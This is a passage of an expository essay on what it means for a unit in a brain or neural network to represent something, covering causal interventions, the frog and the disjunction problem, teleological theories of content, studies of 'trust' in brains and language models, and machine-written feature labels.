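When researchers applied the test to a network that had learned this task, they found no sets of units that corresponded to B₁ and B₂. They found the variables only after rotating the axes of a hidden layer, so the variables corresponded to directions. This is further evidence that the rotation argument matters in practice.

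### Can any model fit any network?

τ could also do something more complicated than rotate the axes. In 2025, Denis Sutter and colleagues proved a result that threatens the whole approach. As Geiger and colleagues report it, if τ can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves the task, under a few mild conditions. The network must be large enough, and its layers must more or less preserve the distinctions between inputs.

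The problem resembles that of the overly powerful probe. If a layer preserves the input, a flexible enough map can reconstruct the input and run any algorithm on it. The researcher then credits the network with a computation that the map performs. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that solves the pairs task but has no part that computes whether the second pair matches. They can still translate it into the simple causal model, but changing one of the model's variables then requires rewriting the rule by which another part of the circuit computes its output.

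Geiger and colleagues accept the proof and still count such a network as implementing the algorithm, in a minimal sense. But they argue that not every true claim of this kind explains much. A good explanation should predict what the system will do with new inputs. If a child solves the task by comparing pairs, she should also manage with pairs of arrows, provided she can tell up from down. A contrived map fitted to shapes and faces gives no reason to expect success with arrows. The maps are also hard to find. Sutter and colleagues knew that such maps existed but couldn't learn the required interventions, even with multi-layer reversible networks.

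A common remedy is to allow only linear maps. Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that variables found this way help predict how language models handle unfamiliar versions of a task, such as prices in Turkish lira. The restriction assumes that networks represent variables linearly, but researchers have found nonlinear representations in small recurrent networks. Geiger and colleagues say that nobody has yet identified a causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model.

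This result is much less of a problem for claims about single units. A researcher who intervenes on one unit's raw activity uses no elaborate map, so little of the computation can happen outside the system. The researcher's remaining freedom is in choosing the unit's label.

### Two readers of the same unit

Suppose two downstream systems take input from the unit u. One moves the animal towards an event, faster when u is higher, and the other turns the animal's eyes towards the event. Most salient events in the animal's environment involve food, so both responses help it.

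Setting u to 3 when nothing has happened makes the animal approach and look. Holding u at 0 after three drops of juice stops both responses. Swapping in the activity from a three-drop trial makes the animal respond to one drop as it normally does to three. A researcher who measured only approach would conclude that u represents value, while one who measured only eye movements would conclude that it represents salience.

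A simple causal model, in which an event sets a variable S and S drives both responses, fits all these results. It fits equally well whether S is called value or salience, because the predictions don't depend on the name. Cutting the connection to one reader would show which behaviour depends on that connection, but it wouldn't change u's activity. Harding's criterion of use doesn't settle whether u represents value or salience either. The animal finds food partly because u carries information about value, and it notices events partly because u carries information about salience. Harding accepts that when researchers can't change one property while controlling for the other, it may be indeterminate which one the activity represents.

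One response is that u represents value for one reader and salience for the other. This is coherent and fits Harding's view that representation is relative to a task, but it makes "u represents value" incomplete unless the speaker names the reader.

The interventions still provide evidence that recordings can't. Suppose u is also slightly higher in the morning, when the animal is more alert. A probe could then decode the time of day from u. But if changing u has no effect on anything the animal does by the clock, researchers have good reason to reject "time of day" as a label. Interventions also let them say that the animal approached because u was high, not just that the two were correlated.

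After the loud tone, u is 2 and the animal walks towards the loudspeaker, where there is no juice. An intervention can show that u's activity caused the approach. But whether that activity was a mistake about value or a correct signal of salience depends on what u is supposed to track.

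## Function and error: what a unit is supposed to track

Asking what u is supposed to track means asking about its function, or what it is for. Philosophers have argued about this kind of question for decades using the example of the frog, which snaps at flies but also at other small things that move like them.

### What the frog's eye responds to

Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959), in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, recorded from single fibres that run from a frog's eye to its brain. They placed a metal hemisphere in front of the eye and used magnets to move objects on its inner surface. Earlier experimenters had mostly used spots of light, but this team also wanted to show the frog things it might eat or flee from.

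One of the four main kinds of fibre they found, the convexity detector, responds to small dark objects with a curved or pointed edge. It didn't respond to a large dark square that entered its field edge first, but it responded well when the square entered corner first. When the team waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass in front of the eye, the fibre didn't respond. It responded strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together.

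Lettvin and colleagues were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers", though the fly-sized object was not a bug. They report that a frog will starve among food that doesn't move, and that any small moving object can fool it. Baker and colleagues mention studies in which frogs reportedly hunted cardboard cutouts shaped and moving roughly like worms.

The 1959 recordings don't trace a path from these fibres to the snap. The frogs lay still during the experiment, and cells deeper in the tectum, the brain area where the fibres end, responded quite differently from the fibres. Philosophers usually discuss a simplified frog, in which a single state responds to small, dark, moving things and triggers the snap. That state might represent a fly, food, or just a small, dark, moving thing. If the frog snaps at a moving black pellet, the state is wrong if it represents a fly or food, but correct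 if it represents a small, dark, moving thing.

### The disjunction problem

The obvious way to choose between these contents is to ask what causes the state. Jerry Fodor showed why this fails, in an argument that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) sets out with a small fox that someone takes for a cat. For the frog it goes as follows:

1. A state represents whatever reliably causes it.
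2. Flies reliably cause the frog's state, but so do pellets that move like flies.
3. So the state represents "fly or moving pellet".
4. When a pellet causes the state, a fly or a moving pellet is present, so the state is correct.
5. The same applies to every other reliable cause, so the state can never be wrong.

This is the disjunction problem, named after the "or" in step 3. Anyone who thinks a representation must be able to misrepresent has to replace the first premise. Counting only what causes the state in normal conditions would help, but this requires a definition of normal conditions that doesn't assume what the state represents.

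Teleological theories try to explain error using biological functions. Most of them define a part's function as whatever earlier parts of its kind did that made natural selection favour them. A part can therefore have a function that it fails to perform. For example, a damaged pineal gland that secretes no melatonin still has the function of secreting it. Similarly, a state could have the function of tracking flies and still occur when there is no fly. L'Hôte (2009) considers this ability to explain error the main advantage of such theories over Fodor's causal theory.

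Theories based on function have their own indeterminacy problem, which PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content* describes as the main objection to them. The frog's detector responded to small, dark, moving things, which helped the frog catch them, get food, and survive and reproduce. All of these effects contributed to the detector's selection, so natural selection alone doesn't determine which one the detector is supposed to track.

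### Five answers

Fred Dretske argued in 1981 that learning fixes a state's content. While an animal or child learns, it is corrected until the state occurs only when a certain thing is present. That thing becomes the state's content, and later responses to anything else are errors. Fodor objected that what would have happened during learning also matters. If a fox had appeared while a child was learning to recognise cats, it would have triggered the child's "cat" state too, so even during learning the state carried only the information that a cat or a fox was present.

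Dretske later added functions to his account. In his terms, a state indicates a condition if, given suitable background circumstances, it occurs only when the condition holds. Although an indication can't be false, a state can fail to indicate what it has the function of indicating. Stich explains that conditioning creates such a function when an internal state comes to cause a movement because it indicates a certain condition. Indicating that condition is then the state's function.

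Dretske himself raised a problem for this view, using water-dwelling bacteria that avoid oxygen. Tiny magnets inside them align with the earth's magnetic field and so guide them down to oxygen-free mud. A bar magnet can lead them up into oxygen-rich water, which kills them. The magnets are then in error if their function is to indicate oxygen-free mud, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Dretske concluded that a state has a definite content only if the animal can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing. By that standard, a frog with one inborn way of detecting prey has no state that definitely means "fly". The requirement also seems to rule out definite content for all inborn perception, and Dretske later appears to have dropped it as a general rule. In *Indication and adaptation*, Godfrey-Smith (1992) argues that Dretske's combination of correlation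 and function fails to produce representation at all, though he thinks its failure points towards a better theory.

Fodor's own theory, developed in books published in 1987 and 1990, relies on what he called asymmetric dependence rather than on history or function. Suppose both cats and foxes cause a certain state. The state means "cat" if foxes would stop causing it if cats did, but cats would still cause it if foxes stopped. On this theory, the frog's state means "small, dark, moving thing". If such things no longer triggered the state, flies wouldn't either, but if flies turned pale and stopped triggering it, dark pellets still would.

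By the same reasoning, the state should represent a certain pattern on the retina, because a pellet triggers the state only by casting that pattern, so the pellet's effect depends on the pattern's effect. Fodor replied that an object can affect the senses in endlessly many ways, so no single pattern plays this role. This reply is more convincing for a person thinking about cats than for a frog with one simple detector. Critics also ask why the dependence holds. The natural explanation, that people mistake foxes for cats, assumes the content that the theory is meant to explain.

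Ruth Millikan explains a signal's content by how the signal is used. Her theory distinguishes a producer, which sends the signal, from a consumer, which acts on it. The content is the condition that had to hold for the consumer's response to succeed in the way that led natural selection to favour it. David Papineau illustrates the idea in *Teleosemantics* with monkeys that climb trees at one alarm call and look up at another. The first call means "leopard" and the second "eagle", because those are the circumstances in which each response helps a monkey to survive. In the frog, the consumer is the system that shoots out the tongue. Its function is to feed the frog, which it can do only if food is there. The state therefore means "frog food", and it is wrong when a pellet triggers it.

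Paul Pietroski's 1992 story of the kimu shows how far such contents can be from anything an animal can detect. The kimu are imaginary creatures with a mutation that makes them enjoy seeing red. They climb a hill every morning to look at the red sunrise, and so happen to avoid predators called snorf that hunt in the valley. Natural selection favours the mutation only because it keeps the kimu away from snorf, so on Millikan's theory their state means "no snorf here". Yet a kimu would walk up to a red flag surrounded by snorf. Millikan accepts the result and distinguishes the property that a state represents from the property that causes it. She argues that a tortoise can represent food even though it can't see that a plant is nutritious. Karen Neander and others reply that this is the wrong kind of content for the science of vision, because the brain has to represent how an object looks before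 it can represent what the object is good for.

On Neander's own theory, what a sensory state represents depends on what natural selection favoured the system for responding to. A system can't have been selected for a sensitivity it never had. The frog's eye is sensitive to size, darkness and movement but not to nutrition, so the state it produces means "small, dark, moving thing". To explain why the state represents the object rather than the pattern on the retina, Neander adds that the system was selected for responding to the pattern as a means of responding to the object. On this view, a healthy frog that snaps at a pellet makes no sensory error. A frog with damage to its thalamus may attack an experimenter's hand or even its own legs, and this does count as a sensory error.

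Neander's theory is hard to extend beyond the senses. Millikan points out that tomorrow has never caused a thought about tomorrow. This doesn't refute Neander's account, which she limited to sensory and perceptual states, but it matters when a neuron is said to represent value. The value of an action depends on future reward, such as juice, which can't cause the neuron to fire now.

In Nicholas Shea's 2018 theory, what a state represents depends on the relations that explain the system's success at a task. A system has representations if it produces an outcome from a range of inputs and in a range of conditions, if selection, learning or the outcome's contribution to survival has stabilised that outcome, and if the system produces it through internal states that stand in useful relations to the world, often correlations. The frog's outcome is getting fed. Its state correlates with food at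 a particular spot, and that correlation explains how it succeeds, so the content is probably something like "food there". Some critics think the conditions are too easy to meet. For example, a plant that closes its flowers in response to either cold or darkness already meets the requirement for a range of inputs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also asks whether Shea's theory, like Millikan's, makes contents too specific. An infected fly doesn't help a frog, so the state might have to mean "food that is not infected".

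| Theory | What the frog's state represents | Is the state wrong about a moving pellet? |
|---|---|---|
| Dretske (1986) | Nothing definite, if the frog has only one way to detect prey | No definite answer |
| Fodor | A small, dark, moving thing | No |
| Millikan | Frog food | Yes |
| Neander | A small, dark, moving thing | No |
| Shea | Probably food at a certain spot | Yes |

All five theories allow a state to be wrong occasionally, but a state might also be wrong every time. Mendelovici (2012) argues in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation* that the theories of Dretske, Fodor and Millikan have trouble with this possibility. In her example, if objects do not have the colours that people see, colour experience misrepresents them in the same way every time, and there is no correct case from which it could get its content.

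### Content as a gloss

The dispute has lasted so long that some philosophers doubt it has an answer. The Brains Blog's *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* recounts a conversation with three philosophers connected to Rutgers University who said people there generally accepted that nobody had properly solved the disjunction problem. The blogger disagreed and thought the theories had made important progress.

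Frances Egan offers a way to do without a solution in a 2014 paper, *How to think about mental content*, and in her 2025 book *Deflating Mental Representation*. She argues that a computational theory of vision needs to specify the mathematical function a mechanism computes and the physical states that compute it. For example, some cells in early vision compute how sharply the light changes from place to place in the image. They would compute the same function in a world where sharp changes came from something other than the edges of objects. Egan treats the claim that the cells represent edges as a gloss, which researchers add to explain how the computation helps an animal see in its usual surroundings.

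On this view, the states that carry content are real and have effects, but the content a researcher assigns to them depends partly on what the researcher wants to explain. A biologist studying how frogs feed may say that a state represents food, while one studying the retina may say that the same state represents a small, dark, moving thing, and both can be right.

Realists can reply that Egan's account leaves the original problem unsolved. If a state's content depends on how researchers choose to describe the state, it also depends on the researchers' thoughts, which have content too. The account therefore can't explain all content without being circular. A defender could restrict it to the states that cognitive science posits and use another theory to explain the content of the researchers' thoughts.

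Shea instead replies that correct representation explains success. Frogs get fed because their state tends to occur when food is there, and this would be true even if nobody studied frogs. Egan has questioned how useful such explanations are, and Shea has answered some of his critics. Shea's argument shows that a theorist can't assign just any content, but not that "food" is the only correct content, because the frog's success also depends on the link between its state and how the prey looks.

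Baker and colleagues think the question of which states are really representations matters less in neuroscience, because many notions of representation are useful there. They add that one can still ask whether a brain really has the structure a particular theory attributes to it. A claim about a unit's causes or effects can be false whether or not its author considers talk of representation a gloss.

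### Errors that the system can detect

Theories based on selection make content depend on the past. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that a chance collision of particles produces an exact copy of him, known as Swampman. Swampman would talk and act just like Davidson, but no part of him would have a history of selection. On the standard teleological theories, he would therefore have no beliefs, and his perceptions would represent nothing. Some defenders say that the intuition against this result is mistaken, while others say that a merely possible creature can't refute a theory about actual minds. Bence Nanay avoids the problem by tying a trait's function to what would contribute to the organism's fitness, regardless of the trait's history.

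Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022), in *What does it mean to represent?*, object that a history of selection lies outside the system and has no effect on what the system does now. A frog can't use facts about what its ancestors ate to find out that it has made a mistake. They propose that a state is supposed to indicate something only to the extent that the system itself can detect when the state is wrong. For example, a person who takes a rope for a snake expects something scaly that can move and bite, and can recognise the mistake if the rope lies still.

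They simulate a small network that does this for salt and sugar. A "salt" unit becomes active when the network registers seeing something white. The network also stores the fact that salt tastes salty. If it then registers tasting but no saltiness, an error unit signals that saltiness is missing. Another kind of error unit signals the presence of something that shouldn't be there. The error units inhibit the "salt" unit, so the network can drop its first interpretation.

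Researchers can test the proposal by looking for error signals and checking whether they change the system's later behaviour. A frog that spat out a pellet and afterwards ignored similar ones would be a better candidate for representing food than a frog that kept snapping at them. But the salt network detects only a conflict between its own signals. If its sense of taste were faulty, it would reject real salt. Deciding which signal is wrong requires already knowing what "salty" and "salt" stand for, so error detection alone can't explain content.

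### Does training give a unit a function?

Natural selection hasn't shaped the units of an artificial network, but several teleological theories allow other sources of function. Dretske and Papineau include learning. Justin Garson argues that a process creates functions if it keeps some parts and discards others, even if the parts don't reproduce. Shea accepts functions that come from a designer. Training fits these descriptions fairly well, because it strengthens the connections that reduce the network's error and weakens others. On such views, a number unit in a trained network can have the function of tracking number, while a similar unit in a network with random weights has no function.

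The training objective, the measure that training is meant to improve, scores only the network's output, so it leaves open what each hidden unit is supposed to track. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that almost fits their simple causal model of the task with two pairs of objects. On one pair that doesn't match, its hidden units go into the state that normally goes with a match, and the network gives the wrong answer. Under the simple model, it seems natural to say that the units misrepresent the pair. But a more complicated model, which treats this one pair as an exception, fits the network perfectly, and under that model the units have done exactly what they always do.

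Calling the units' state an error requires a reason to prefer the simple model even though it fits slightly worse. Geiger and colleagues suggest that simpler models may generally predict better. They also cite a 2022 proposal by Cameron Buckner, on which the simple model describes what the network is being pulled towards if the larger system treats the network's answer as a mistake and tends to correct it.

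During training, the algorithm acts as that larger system by comparing each answer with the correct one and changing the weights. Once training stops, the weights stay fixed and nothing corrects the network. On a theory that bases function on history, the units keep the function that training gave them. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya require the system to detect its own errors, and they argue that a network that only passes signals forwards can't do so. If such a network has learned to recognise age from wrinkles and classifies a young face with painted wrinkles as "old", it has made no mistake by its own criterion, because the wrinkles are there.

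The training objective also matters in this example. If training compared the network's answers with people's real ages, "old" is wrong by the standard used to train it. If the network only learned to reproduce pictures of faces, its objective rewarded accurate wrinkles and didn't involve age.

### A unit trained only on rewards

Even when a network is trained to predict the right quantity, the training may not determine what a unit tracks. Suppose a network has to predict the value of each event from the activity of one hidden unit, and is trained only on rewards of 0, 1 and 3 drops of juice. On these events, a unit that computes value has the same activity as a unit that computes salience, as u does. If the output copies the unit's activity, a network with either unit has zero error on every trial, so further training doesn't change it.

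They come apart only on events outside the training set:

| New event | Correct value | Output with a value unit | Output with a salience unit | Squared error with the salience unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak puff | −1 | −1 | 1 | 4 |
| Strong puff | −3 | −3 | 3 | 36 |
| Loud tone | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The two networks differ even before anyone tries a puff, because their weights already determine how each unit would respond. Theories differ on whether there is also already a fact about what each unit represents.

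Fodor's theory implies that u represents salience, and always has, because rewards affect u only by being salient. Neander's theory would give the same answer if extended to a unit like u. On Millikan's theory, the answer depends on which part of the brain is reading u. The part that moves the animal towards an event has helped the animal in the past because there was juice to find, so for that part u represents reward, and its response to the tone is an error. Shea's theory probably gives this answer too, since the link between u and juice explains why approaching worked.

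Dretske's appeal to learning gives no clear answer, for the reason Fodor pointed out. A penalty would have raised u during training if one had occurred, so u never carried information about reward as distinct from penalty. Other philosophers accept that some contents are indeterminate. Daniel Dennett sees no problem in this, and Papineau held in 1998 that creatures without beliefs and desires have states with indeterminate content, though he later changed his mind. In 2021, Karl Bergman compared the indeterminacy in the frog's case to ordinary vagueness and argued that it need not spread to human thought. For Egan, "value" may be an acceptable gloss when researchers are explaining how the animal finds juice, but a poor one when they want to explain its response to the tone.

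Geiger and colleagues would judge u by how it handles new cases. If the child in their example succeeded with faces but not with arrows, they would conclude that her internal state represents sameness only within a limited domain, if it represents sameness at all. By the same reasoning, u represents at most "value among rewards", and the puffs show that the broader label was never justified.

The proposal about error detection suggests an experiment. Researchers could play the loud tone many times to two groups of animals, one free to walk to the loudspeaker and find no juice, the other kept in place. Both groups will get used to the tone, which makes it less salient. But if the animals that were free to check later approach much less than the others, their brains are probably correcting the approach when juice fails to appear. That would be evidence that the system controlling movement uses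 u as a sign of reward, even though u follows salience.

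## The label "trust" and fuller descriptions of a unit

The researchers who recorded from u could measure value in drops of juice, but nobody can measure trust so directly. The word can mean a belief that a colleague will do her job, a willingness to hand over money, or an impression that a review is honest. Researchers who look for trust in a brain or a network have to choose something measurable to stand for it, and they usually label the results "trust" whatever they chose.

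### An "intention to trust" in the brain

King-Casas, Tomlin and colleagues (2005), in *Getting to Know You*, scanned the brains of 48 pairs of people while they played ten rounds of a game for money. In each round, one player (the investor) could send up to 20 units of money to the other (the trustee). The trustee received triple the amount sent and decided how much to send back.

The team measured how generously the investor responded to the trustee's last move. If the trustee had cut the repaid share by 10 percentage points and the investor still raised the invested share by 10, the investor scored +20. This score was the best predictor of the trustee's next change in repayment, with a correlation of 0.56. The head of the trustee's caudate nucleus responded more to generous investors than to mean ones. This brain region is part of the striatum, where other researchers had reported action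 values.

King-Casas and colleagues counted a larger repayment as an increase in trust. They subtracted the caudate's response in rounds followed by a smaller repayment from its response in rounds followed by a larger one, and called the difference the "intention to trust". This difference peaked about 10 seconds after the trustee saw the investment in rounds 3 and 4, but about 4 seconds before the trustee saw it in rounds 7 and 8. In a separate version of the game without scans, trustees became better at guessing the next investment over the same rounds, so the team suggested that the trustee's brain was building a model of the investor.

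The measurement does not fully support the label "trust". The team chose the caudate because it responded more to generous investors, and trustees tended to repay generous investors more. So even if the caudate responded only to generosity, its activity would differ before larger and smaller repayments. Researchers could separate a response to generosity from a signal of trust by comparing rounds in which the investor was equally generous but the trustee's next repayment rose in some and fell in others.

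The earlier peak in later rounds doesn't establish that "trust" is the right label, because it may reflect the trustee's expectation of a generous investment. King-Casas and colleagues compare the shift to one in dopamine neurons, which first respond to juice and later to a light that predicts it, and they call the change in investment the "social juice". If that comparison is right, the activity predicts reward, and researchers might well have called it value in an experiment with real juice. A larger repayment also tended to bring a larger investment in the next round, so even a trustee who cared only about money had a reason to repay more.

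The paper concludes that the caudate receives or computes information about both the fairness of the partner's decision and the intention to repay it with trust. Caltech's press release, *Scientists Use fMRI to Catch Test Subjects in the Act of Trusting*, omits fairness and says that the activity "demonstrates" an intention to trust, whereas the paper reports a correlation.

### A direction made from two hundred stories

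In artificial networks, researchers can measure every unit, but they still have to choose examples of trust. Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Alignment With Human Trust Models*, looked for trust in GPT-J-6B, an older language model with 28 layers:

1. They had another model, GPT-4o, write 100 one-line stories in which a software engineer called Katherine trusts her colleague Alice, and 100 that show the opposite.
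2. They ran GPT-J on each story and averaged its activity over all the words, which gave 4,096 numbers per layer.
3. They averaged these numbers over the positive stories and over the negative ones, subtracted the second average from the first, and averaged the differences over the layers.

The result is a single direction for "Katherine trusts Alice". The team made directions in the same way for other concepts, which came from five theories of trust known by their authors' names. They then compared each of these directions with the trust direction using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions.

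| Theory | Average cosine with trust | Concepts above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Castelfranchi | 0.73 | 8 of 10 |
| Marsh | 0.70 | 7 of 9 |
| McAllister | 0.67 | 4 of 5 |
| McKnight | 0.66 | 5 of 6 |
| Mayer | 0.45 | 5 of 9 |

Debnath and colleagues conclude that GPT-J's representation of trust is closest to Castelfranchi's theory, in which trust is a mental state made up of beliefs about the other person's competence, willingness and predictability. But the ranking is sensitive to how the theories are compared. Counting the concepts above 0.6 favours theories with many concepts, and McKnight's theory comes first when ranked by the share of its concepts above 0.6. The averages also depend heavily on one concept, benevolence. Without it, McKnight's theory would have the highest average of the five, at 0.83.

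Alice's willingness to help Katherine has a cosine of 0.89 with trust, but her benevolence, which the prompt describes as kindly helping Katherine and expecting nothing in return, has a cosine of −0.14. Katherine's willingness to take a risk to help Alice has a cosine of −0.85. The team infers that GPT-J doesn't link risk and benevolence to trust as Mayer's theory does. That is possible, but it would be odd for a model to treat helping and kindly helping so differently.

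The stories may explain the difference, because subtracting two averages keeps everything that differs between the two sets. In one positive story for willingness, Alice plans a team event because Katherine is too busy. In a negative one, Katherine asks for help and Alice sends her to IT support. The stories differ in Alice's willingness, but also in who acts first, whether anyone makes a request, and how pleasant the scene is. In the negative stories for benevolence, Alice deliberately harms Katherine, so these stories differ from the positive ones in other ways too.

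Such shared differences can produce high cosines between unrelated concepts. Suppose two directions each consist of a part specific to the concept, with length 1, and a common part for "pleasant scene at the office", with length 2. If the specific parts are at right angles to each other and to the common part, the cosine between the two directions is

(2 × 2) / (1² + 2²) = 0.8

This is well above 0.6, although the directions share nothing except the pleasant scene.

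The threshold of 0.6 doesn't rule this out. Debnath and colleagues chose it by comparing directions for 30 emotions and attitudes, half positive and half negative, each in two versions (Katherine towards Alice, and Alice towards Katherine). About 20 percent of the 1,770 pairs had a cosine above 0.6, so 0.6 is roughly the 80th percentile. A fifth of any set of scores is above that percentile, however closely related the concepts are. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions would have a cosine very close to 0, so a threshold as high as 0.6 suggests that many of these directions have a lot in common.

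Nearly all the concepts in the trust theories are positive, so they should be compared with other positive concepts. In 870 of the 1,770 pairs, both concepts are positive or both are negative. If all the pairs above the threshold are among these, about 41 percent of the 870 pass. Of the 20 different concepts from the theories, 14 passed, or 70 percent, but a better test would compare the cosines for competence and honesty with those for happiness and patience.

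The study shows that the stories differ along the trust direction, but not that GPT-J uses that direction. Debnath and colleagues suggest adding such directions to a model's activity to make its behavior more trustworthy. If the trust direction also contains the pleasant scene, the intervention would add that too.

### Reviews that readers trust

Yeo, Churina and Jaidka (2026), in *Do You Trust Me?*, use "trust" to mean how trustworthy readers found a text. Their 1,400 texts are people's accounts of expensive things they had bought. They ran three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on the texts. For each attention head, they trained a linear probe on the head's activity at the last word of the prompt to predict whether readers had rated the text's trustworthiness as high or low.

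The best head was right for 66.5 percent of the test texts in Llama, 61.8 percent in Qwen and 66.9 percent in Mistral. The team's scores for the two classes imply that about 55 percent of the texts count as "high", so always answering "high" would be right about that often. The best heads beat that by 7 to 12 percentage points.

Some of this margin may come from picking the best head. Llama has 1,024 attention heads, and the test set contains 280 texts. If 1,024 independent probes guessed at random, the best would score about 60 percent. Real heads are not independent, so the best chance score would probably be somewhat lower, but Qwen's 61.8 percent is still not a strong result. The signal is probably real in at least some of the models, since probes on the residual stream also found it, mostly in the middle and later layers.

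Yeo and colleagues describe the signal as implicitly encoded, without explicit supervision. But their prompt told the models that they were evaluators of trustworthiness and asked them to answer "high" or "low", and the team recorded the activity just before the answer. The signal may therefore reflect a judgment that the prompt requested. Asking the models to summarize the review instead would better test whether they encode trustworthiness without being asked to judge it.

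The team also decoded other ratings from the same activity. The writers' fairness, certainty and joy scored well, while difficulty, disgust and the feeling that circumstances were in control scored worse. Yeo and colleagues see this as support for psychological theory, because the ratings that matter most for trust were the easiest to decode. However, they compare the ratings by F1, which combines the share of "high" answers that are correct with the share of high texts that the probe finds. F1 depends heavily on how common the high texts are:

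| Share of texts that are "high" | F1 for always answering "high" |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.18 |
| 55% | 0.71 |
| 80% | 0.89 |

For trustworthiness, always answering "high" would give an F1 of 0.71, while the best heads scored between 0.66 and 0.69. A constant answer can score higher than a useful probe because F1 gives no credit for correctly identifying low texts. Yeo and colleagues don't report the shares for the other ratings, but the dataset's original description, *The PEACE-Reviews dataset* (Yeo and Jaidka, 2023), suggests that they vary widely. It reports that fewer than 10 percent of texts fell into the top third of the scale for difficulty or for control by circumstances, and that disgust was the main emotion in only 2 percent. These ratings were the hardest to decode, so the pattern may reflect how common each rating is and have little to do with trust.

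Each of the 700 writers described one good purchase and one bad one. Yeo and Jaidka found that the combination of ratings that best separated the emotions mainly separated pleasant ones from unpleasant ones. A probe could therefore predict joy, and probably fairness too, by detecting whether the purchase went well. Researchers could check whether the trustworthiness probes do the same by training and testing them on the bad purchases only.

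### Labels written by a language model

Debnath, Yeo and their colleagues chose the word "trust" first and then looked for activity that matched it. Researchers who study learned features start from the activity and need a word for it. Because no team can read examples for hundreds of thousands of features, they have language models label them.

In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI published a method for explaining neurons that many later projects adapted. They showed GPT-4 the texts on which a neuron was most active, along with the neuron's activity on each word, and asked for a short explanation. Then a model given only the explanation guessed the neuron's activity on other texts. The explanation's score was essentially the correlation between the guesses and the real activity. Of the 307,200 neurons they labelled in GPT-2 XL, only a little over 1,000 had an explanation scoring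 at least 0.8.

Later the same year, Jing Huang and colleagues tested the explanations that looked best. They checked whether each neuron was active on every text that fitted its explanation and no others, and whether changing its activity had the effect the explanation implied. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates and little or no causal effect.

An earlier study, published by Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues in 2021, explains part of the problem. They looked at the sentences that most strongly activated single neurons in BERT. A neuron's top sentences from one dataset often had a clear theme, but its top sentences from another dataset had a different one. Someone who used only one dataset would have had no reason to doubt a label based on that theme.

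More recent methods are designed to correct for this. In 2024, Gonçalo Paulo and colleagues wrote labels from texts sampled across a feature's whole range of activity, then scored the labels by asking a language model to pick out the texts on which the feature was active. This takes less compute than having the model guess the activity on every word, and it counts weak responses as well as strong ones.

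Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues learned features with machine-written labels, gives two labels for one feature of Llama 3.1 8B. Different language models wrote them using different methods. The first label is "trust". The second describes mentions of trust relationships, especially phrases in which parties or components are "trusted". A reader of the first label would expect the feature to be active in texts about friends and colleagues, while a reader of the second would expect it to be active in a computer-security manual that mentions a trusted component. The feature is active on only about 7 in every 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), so a researcher could read a good sample of those cases and find out which label is better.

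Labels that sound alike can also belong to very different features. One feature of GPT-2 Small is labeled "phrases related to trust and reliance on others", and the tokens whose probability it raises most include "worthiness" and "trusting". But Neuronpedia lists it as active on 6.93 percent of tokens. Text mentions trust much less often than that, so the feature must respond mostly to other things. Another feature in the same model is labeled "references to trust and credibility" on Neuronpedia, yet the tokens it promotes include "nefarious", "shady" and "unethical". It may respond to doubts about people's honesty, which "trust" describes badly. A feature of Gemma 2B is labeled "concepts related to trust and its underlying factors", and the tokens that Neuronpedia lists for it include the Italian word "paradiso" and a type of Python error message. The label may still fit the texts that activate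 the feature, because a feature's direct effect on the next word need not resemble what triggers it.

### How a label can fit the top texts perfectly and miss most of the activity

An invented unit shows how much a label based on the top texts can leave out. Researchers record its activity on 1,000 texts:

| Subject of the text | Number of texts | Activity on each | Share of total activity |
|---|---|---|---|
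| Trust between people | 20 | 10 | 14% |
| Contracts and security | 400 | 3 | 86% |
| Anything else | 580 | 0 | 0% |

The label "trust" fits all 20 of the texts with the highest activity, but texts about trust contribute only 200 of the unit's total activity of 1,400. Fewer than 5 percent of the 420 texts on which the unit is active are about trust.

A test may miss this, depending on which texts it includes. Suppose the researchers score the label on the top 20 texts and 20 random ones, of which roughly 8 will be about contracts or security. The correlation between "about trust" and the unit's activity is then 0.97, compared with 0.64 on all 1,000 texts. The dataset also matters, as Bolukbasi and colleagues found for BERT. In a collection of legal documents with no stories about friendship, the top texts would all be contracts, and the researchers would label the same unit "contracts".

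The label "trust" can still be correct when texts about trust account for only a small share of the unit's activity. If a downstream reader responds only to activity above 5, only texts about trust affect it. If it responds to any activity above 2, texts about contracts and security trigger it 20 times as often as texts about trust do.

### Longer descriptions

The most complete alternative to a label is the unit's full response profile, its activity on every text in a stated collection. However, few people can take in a thousand numbers, and no one can use the profile to predict the unit's activity on a new text unless someone finds a pattern in it.

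The unit's weights don't depend on any collection of texts. A unit in one of Llama 3.1 8B's MLPs has 8,192 incoming weights and 4,096 outgoing ones. Together with the rest of the network, they determine how the unit responds to every possible input and what its activity contributes. But a large weight from one number in the residual stream means little unless you know what information that number carries. The lists of promoted tokens on Neuronpedia translate a feature's outgoing direction into words, but they cover only its direct effect on the output, not its effects through later layers.

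A more readable description lists several conditions, each with its share of the unit's total activity. For the invented unit, this could be "trust between people, activity 10, 14 percent of the total; contracts and security, activity 3, 86 percent", which is exact and takes hardly more effort than the single word. Real units rarely divide so neatly, and the shares depend on how common each kind of text is in the collection. The researcher also has to choose the groups. Grouping trust, contracts and security as "relying on others" would give one condition that covers all the activity but hides the difference between 10 and 3.

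Natural language autoencoders don't require a researcher to choose the categories. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built them at Anthropic from two copies of the language model under study. One copy receives the activity h of the residual stream at a single token and writes a few paragraphs about it. The other receives only the text and tries to rebuild h. The team trains both to make the result, ĥ, as close to h as possible, and measures success by the fraction of variance explained:

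FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

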